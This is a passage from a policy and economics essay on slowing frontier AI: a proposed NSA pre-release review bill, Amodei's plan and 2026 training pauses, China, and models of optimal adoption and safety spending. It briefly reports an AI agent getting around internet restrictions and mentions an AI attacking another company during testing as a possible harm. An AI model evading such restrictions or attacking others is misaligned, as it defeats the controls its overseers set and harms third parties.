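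He introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, which it could extend once by another 30, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk.

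This exception is probably meant to stop a slow review from becoming a ban. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could block a model for months without finding anything wrong with it, and a hostile administration could do the same to a company it disliked. The agency also has more reason to hurry if missing the deadline has consequences.

The drawback is that an understaffed reviewer lets models through unexamined. If each review takes the full 60 days and a team can review only one model at a time, it can review about six a year. The table shows how many models a year would then reach the public without a finished review.

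| Review teams | If developers release 20 models a year | If they release 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the law made developers wait for a decision instead, the same numbers would measure how much the queue grew each year. The United States has tried both rules for new chemicals. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the Environmental Protection Agency acted. Congress then required the agency to decide first, and a backlog built up.

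The choice of rule also affects who wants the agency to have enough staff. If developers have to wait for a review, they lose money when the agency is slow, so they have a reason to support its budget. This is partly why drug companies accepted fees in 1992. If models are released automatically, a company that dislikes reviews can get rid of them without a repeal of the law by lobbying for a smaller agency budget. A compromise would be to release most models automatically but hold any model whose first tests showed a large jump in dangerous capabilities.

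Neither rule would slow development much. Delaying every release by 60 days would leave the time between releases the same. Developers could also keep using a new model internally during the review, including to build the next one.

### Amodei's plan and the pauses of 2026

Amodei wants development itself to slow down. In the same September essay he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. His plan has three steps:

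1. Frontier developers admit outside evaluators.
2. They coordinate with each other on how fast to advance.
3. Governments around the world, including authoritarian ones, cooperate on the same goal.

Anthropic can take only the first step alone. The second could break antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, drafted an amendment that would exempt companies that coordinate to delay or limit AI development for security reasons, provided they make a written submission beforehand. However, companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out. Anthropic is also among the leading AI companies, which tend to gain when everyone stops.

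Developers had already paused some work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote that month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After one of OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause covering the training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

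These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work during an investment boom, but they are weaker evidence that companies could slow down for long. The companies acted after their own systems had misbehaved, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run.

Short pauses also set a developer back much less than long ones. If time horizons double every four months, a developer that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind a rival that keeps going. After a one-year pause, the rival's models could do tasks eight times as long, and after a two-year pause, 64 times as long.

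Heavy investment raises the bill further. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, half of them for research and development. If it could rent out each one for $2 an hour, leaving the research half idle would cost:

- for two weeks: 870,000 × 336 hours × $2 = about $0.6 billion
- for a year: 870,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = about $15 billion

OpenAI could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. But if every developer did that at once, lower prices for computing would reduce what they earned from the chips, while the rent on data centers under long leases would stay the same. A year-long slowdown would therefore need the agreement of lenders and landlords, or a government willing to impose losses on them.

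### China and the cost of waiting

The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A 60-day review is shorter than that lead, but a year-long American pause would exceed it.

Chinese developers might not pull ahead, however. They have about a seventh as much computing power as American developers, and they train their models partly on the outputs of American models, which would stop improving. Tighter export controls could provide more time. Lau and colleagues describe the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding some chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. But tighter controls might also make China less willing to join the worldwide agreement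 that Amodei's third step requires.

The other objection is that delay postpones the benefits. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure major diseases. If AI would eventually save 100,000 lives a year, reaching that point a year later would mean 100,000 more deaths. But a disaster could kill more people than that, and some of its damage might be permanent. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that the best way to regulate a new technology depends critically on how large its potential harm is compared with its benefits.

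### When slower adoption is optimal

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when it is worth waiting to adopt a new technology. In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

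Nobody knows at first whether the technology is harmful, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that it is. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, and that if it is, the harm has a 5% chance of appearing in any year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that AI is harmful falls to about 13%.

A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output is greater than the expected loss:

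*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ ÷ (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates, and *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector. *μ* is the current belief that the new technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly chance that the harm appears if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. *δ* measures the damage, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The square brackets contain the lifetime loss to a sector that gets stuck.

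Suppose a sector produces 100 with the old technology and 120 with the new one, so the gain from switching is 20. The old technology improves by 1% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the sector has a 30% chance of getting stuck. A disaster has a 1% chance (20% × 5%) of happening this year and would do damage equal to twice the new technology's output.

- If the new technology improves by 2% a year, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.3 × (2,500 + 4,000) = 19.5. The sector should adopt it now.
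- If it improves by 3% a year, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.3 × (2,500 + 6,000) = 25.5. The sector should wait.

When a new technology could do great damage, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the possible damage grows with the technology. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little, since most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find that raising the growth rate can at first speed up adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner, but that past some point, raising it further slows adoption.

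In the example with 3% growth, the sector should wait a little under two years before adopting the technology, and a sector where a disaster would do twice as much damage should wait more than ten. The best policy is therefore to let safe sectors adopt early and dangerous ones later. Companies won't do this on their own if other people bear much of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If the government can't set them, it can help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

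This is a better argument for rules on using AI in hospitals or power grids than for a pause in training. In the model, harm comes only from adoption, and the technology improves at the same rate whatever regulators do. It therefore leaves out harm done before adoption, such as an AI system attacking another company during testing. It also includes no foreign rival, so it can't be used to answer the objection about China.

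Another important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people instead learn mainly from experience, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, they learn less by waiting. A limited release would be better than a complete ban in that case, because it would produce evidence while exposing fewer people than a full release.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

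The economist Charles Jones has asked how much society should give up to make AI safer. In a 2023 model that Acemoglu and Lensman discuss, AI raises growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. Whether to use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If a second car or house adds little to someone's life, even enormous growth isn't worth much risk of death.

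In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates what reducing the risk is worth. He starts with the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also uses the value Americans place on small reductions in their own risk of death, which implies about $10 million per life saved. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is slightly more than a year's GDP per head, or about 5% of GDP a year over 20 years.

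This assumes the money removes the whole risk, which nobody can promise. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if people cared nothing about future generations. In the United States, that would be about $323 billion a year, more than half of what Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI there in 2026.

Smaller sums are much easier to defend. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, a $100 million annual budget for the American testing center would need to prevent ten deaths a year on average to be worthwhile, and the $800 million levy would need to prevent 80. Preventing one disaster that would have killed 1,000 people would justify the smaller budget for a century. The $323 billion is harder to defend because nobody has measured how much safety an extra dollar buys, and the people who could spend it well are already scarce.
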